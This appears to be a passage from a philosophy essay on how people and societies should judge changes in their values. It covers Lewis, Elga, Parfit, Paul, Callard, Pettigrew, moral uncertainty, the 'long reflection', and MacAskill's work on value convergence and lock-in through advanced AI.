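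One might expect every method to come out best by its own estimate, but Lewis shows otherwise for a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose that objects come in k kinds, and that sᵢ of the s objects observed so far are of kind i. The probability that the next one is of kind i is then

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where λ measures caution. With two kinds and a single observation, the probability that the next object is of the same kind is 2/3 if λ = 2, and 1 if λ = 0.

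Lewis proves that, on a measure of accuracy Carnap had used, exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample, meaning that a person who uses it will estimate that it is the most accurate. Suppose there are ten objects, none of them observed yet. His equations imply that a person who uses the method with caution λ will estimate that the method with caution 9λ/(10 + λ) is the most accurate. If she starts at 2, she should move to 1.5, then to about 1.17, and so on towards 0. Only the method with λ = 0 is immodest, and anyone who uses it is certain, before seeing any of the objects, that all ten are of the same kind. The person who started at 2 would have approved of every step towards this absurd result. Lewis prefers to reject the measure of accuracy rather than accept the result.

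Lewis says that a method that recommends a rival over itself cannot keep a person's trust. Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, makes the stronger claim that such a method's advice is incoherent. He uses the example of *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. Imagine that it also reviews consumer magazines and has ranked itself first for twenty-eight years in a row. A reader complains that the editors exempt themselves from their own rigorous standards. The editors can reply that when they recommend a toaster, they present their recommendation as a good one, and that they cannot consistently do so while calling a magazine with contrary recommendations better. Readers could not follow their advice if they said to buy only toaster X and also to follow a rival that recommends only toaster Y.

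Elga directs the argument against the view that people should always move towards the opinion of a trusted adviser who disagrees with them. If the adviser rejects this view, following it means moving away from it. Elga concludes that a coherent view can include giving ground on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. Littlejohn replies that a person could suspend judgment about whether giving ground is right and still keep doing so. These do not conflict in the way that having to buy two different toasters conflicts with being allowed to buy only one. Littlejohn's reply seems correct, at least against the simple form of the argument, because doubting a rule is different from being told to follow a contrary one.

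The same limit applies to moral standards. If a person ranks moral outlooks by all her standards together, her own should come first, or she has reason to change it. But she learns almost nothing from the ranking about whether her outlook is correct, since a crystal-gazer could get the same result. In Lewis's view, a method must at least rank itself first, and choosing among the methods that do requires other grounds.

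People can still revise their standards or defer to others despite the limit. The editors of *Consumer Reports* could send readers elsewhere for advice about wine, withdraw last year's ratings of kettles, and estimate that one in ten of their current ratings is wrong. A woman could let her sister decide what the two of them owe their father, because the sister knows him better. If she found that a rival set of standards was better, judged by her own standards as a whole, she could adopt it, provided she stopped following the old set where the two conflict.

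### Whose values should judge the change?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. As a socialist, he plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her, and tells her to regard him as a different man if he loses his ideals. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one cannot release her from it.

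We have some reason to judge the change by the young man's values. He formed them before he had an estate to lose, and he foresaw how comfort might affect him. But he knew less then about farming and about having children who expected an inheritance. If early values always took priority, John Newton could have signed a similar document as a young slave trader and bound himself never to listen to an abolitionist.

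In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt the earlier self's judgment. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, and also change what they care about. She imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires and say they would never go back. He can't work out beforehand what it would be like, and he can't simply rely on his friends, because becoming vampires changed what they want. Paul suggests that he could still choose by asking whether he wants to discover what such a life is like. This may be a reasonable way to decide about having children, but it is a poor way to decide whether to become someone who no longer cares about strangers.

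Agnes Callard gives the later self more authority in *Aspiration* (2018). Her example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to love music she cannot yet appreciate. The student knows that she doesn't fully grasp her reason for taking the class and expects to understand it once she has changed. She looks up to the person she is trying to become and judges her present taste by that person's. This describes many good changes well, but a recruit to a secret police force might work just as patiently at becoming able to torture prisoners, trusting that he will see the point later. The process has the same form in both cases, so we need to look at something else to tell them apart.

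Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that if a person completely trusts how an adviser responds to evidence, she should believe what she expects the adviser would believe given her own extra evidence. The adviser can be her own future self. The music student might have this trust in her later ear. The young nobleman explicitly lacks it, because he expects his later opinions to come from comfort.

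Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should count all his selves. The value of an option is a weighted average of the values that his past, present and future selves give it:

V = w₁ × past + w₂ × present + w₃ × future,

with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the nobleman uses this method in middle age, and that his selves rate the two options from 0 to 10 as follows. The future ratings come from the man he would become after choosing that option.

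| | Past self | Present self | Future self | V with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | V with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Keep it | 0 | 8 | 9 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

He should keep the land under the first set of weights and give it away under the second. Pettigrew thinks rationality permits a wide range of weights, so the method organises the nobleman's decision without settling it. It also requires a common scale for comparing his selves' ratings, but a passionate young man may rate everything 0 or 10. Most people also come to approve of what they have done, so the future ratings favour whichever option would leave him more contented. The method measures how much his selves want each option, which is a reasonable basis for choosing a career. A moral realist would care more about which self is likely to be right, and might trust the young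 man on one point because he is indifferent to money and the older man on another because he has experience of farming.

A change in someone's values is better judged by whether their earlier and later selves would both accept the reason for it than by either self's opinion of the result. At twenty-five the nobleman could have agreed that he should keep the land if the peasants would lose it to moneylenders within a year, but not that he should keep it if he grew fond of the house. If the older man can cite a reason of the first kind, he has probably learned something. It is also a good sign if he can still argue for giving the land away as well as he once did, because then he has not simply forgotten the argument.

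As with Anna's record of her earlier views, failing the test is a reason to look harder at what caused the change, but it doesn't show that the change was for the worse.

### Precautions against a bad path

People can also take precautions before they know whether a change is good. The most familiar is to move in small, reversible steps. Suppose a community thinks that a new moral rule has a 0.8 chance of being right, and that adopting it would bring a gain of 10 if it is right and a loss of 20 if it is wrong. Adopting it permanently is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A trial costs 1 but allows the community to withdraw at no further cost if it notices a mistake. If q is the chance of noticing a mistake that is there, the trial is worth

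0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 20 − 1 = 3 + 4q.

The trial is therefore better only if q is greater than one quarter. Most policies meet this condition easily, but a moral rule can change the standards of the people who live under it. If they come to see the rule as obviously right, q may be close to zero, and the change is irreversible in practice even though they are free to reverse it. Expiry dates like those Williams recommends help a little, since people at least have to discuss the rule again.

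Preserving dissent raises q more directly. If some people still hold the old view and can defend it in public, the majority will keep hearing objections it can no longer think of itself. Protecting an opinion doesn't require protecting the practice it defends. For example, Britain could have let slave owners go on arguing for slavery after 1833 without letting them keep slaves.

A third precaution is to have several reasoners or groups work separately and in different orders. If three groups each have an independent 0.3 chance of reaching the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, the chance that they disagree is 0.63, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.027. Disagreement warns them of an error, and a single group would get no such warning. The groups have to record their conclusions before they compare notes. If they share an upbringing or a reading list, they are more likely to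 all be wrong together than these figures suggest.

Finally, a person can avoid committing herself fully to one moral view. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that, where the comparison is possible, she should choose by the average of how good each option is according to the different views, weighted by how probable she thinks each view is. Suppose Anna gives a probability of p to the view that only totals matter. On that view, ruining a few people to benefit millions is 2 units better than refusing. On the rival view it is 10 units worse. The average favours ruining them only if

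2p − 10(1 − p) > 0,

that is, if p is greater than about 0.83. If reading the evolutionary book first would leave Anna at 0.7 and reading the cases first would leave her at 0.2, she should refuse in both cases. Her beliefs would still depend on the order of the books, but her action would not.

This seems to me the most promising precaution

 for someone who has to act before the question is settled. It does require a common scale for different moral views, and a view with enormous stakes can dominate the average even if it is very improbable.

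### The long reflection

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) apply such precautions to humanity as a whole. Both propose that once humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe, it should enter a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best before it does anything irreversible. Ord thinks people would need enough confidence in the general direction before each irreversible step, but not everyone would have to do philosophy, and people could act before the reflection was finished.

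The economist Robin Hanson called this a very bad idea in a 2021 blog post. He argues that large changes that nobody can practically undo mostly result from many small local choices, so only a very powerful world government could prevent them, and that such a government might never give up its power. This is a serious objection to a worldwide pause, but a weaker one to delaying a few identifiable decisions, such as who may settle other star systems. MacAskill himself treats the full proposal as an ideal that the world could at best approximate.

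Path dependence raises a further difficulty because a single worldwide discussion would take up the considerations in only one order. However long it lasted, nobody would know where another order would have led. The case for waiting is therefore stronger if separate societies would eventually reach the same conclusions.

### Would societies converge?

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and act on it. They discuss this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

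They argue that present agreement is a poor guide. People with different values all want health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences can both support a hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of uniform bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second would see little value in that. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long conflict with the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

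Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have so far done little moral reflection. They compare people to two walkers who leave the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Their essay describes reflection as a partly random walk. In a purely random walk with steps of length 1, two walkers who start together are typically √(2n) apart after n steps, or 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. But if each walker also moves a tenth of the way towards the same fixed point at every step, the typical distance never exceeds about 3.2. The analogy therefore shows what happens if nothing draws reasoners together, but the question at issue is whether anything does.

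Their main argument considers whether moral realism is true or false. If it is true, they expect the correct view to strike most people as strange, even alien. People might then accept it without acting on it, or avoid learning about it because they would feel obliged to act. If realism is false and correct values depend on each person's idealised deliberation, people have no common target. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best, among a vast number that nobody has yet had, and on how much weight to give their first intuitions and simplicity.

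The second half of this argument is stronger because it fits the simulations of reflective equilibrium, in which reasoners with different starting points usually reached different results. The first half relies on a guess about what the moral truth is like, and some people have made great sacrifices to follow demanding moral views, as William Brisbane did when he freed his slaves.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human and remove many factual and logical errors. They think this makes convergence more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since people could start with different values and choose AI advisers that share them, much as politicians choose advisers now. Others may not want to act on the results of open-ended reflection.

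They are more hopeful about compromise. If most people wanted a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. If such bargains worked, it would matter less that different paths lead to different values. But two groups that each want to use every resource in their own way have little to trade, and someone could threaten to mistreat animals to extort concessions from people who care about them. Trade is also better suited to dividing resources than to deciding what a government may do to a person. Ben would not think it acceptable to ruin a few people just because Anna had offered him something in return.

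### How early choices could last

If societies don't converge, much depends on whether they can still change course later. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) concerns effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is likely to be.

Few choices have had such effects so far, partly because rulers die and cannot fix the values of their successors. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove these obstacles. A government could have AI systems enforce a constitution indefinitely, and keep copies of the original system to check that later versions interpreted the constitution the same way. Much longer lives would let people hold power for longer, and parents or governments might be able to choose the values of the next generation. People could also alter their own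 preferences. Someone who chose to obey a religious teacher might also choose to keep wanting to obey, and would then have no wish to reconsider.

Such changes would weaken the precautions described above. MacAskill points out that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people must defend their views against opponents. A world dictator would not have to listen to anyone. Even without a dictator, a society that designed its children to share its values would lose the fresh judgment that new generations bring.

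MacAskill also argues that a lasting regime need not be secure at the start. Its leaders might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. If each extension has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of surviving twenty of them is about 12 per cent. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent.

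MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects this persistent, because he expects AI to bring very rapid technological change and because there is plenty of historical evidence that powerful people want to entrench themselves. They would not need bad motives to do so. He observes that it could seem reckless not to entrench one's values if a fascist regime might otherwise take over, and that a fascist could reason the same way about liberal democracy. People who want to keep moral questions open face a version of this problem, because they would have to entrench some rules to protect debate and choose those rules by their current standards.
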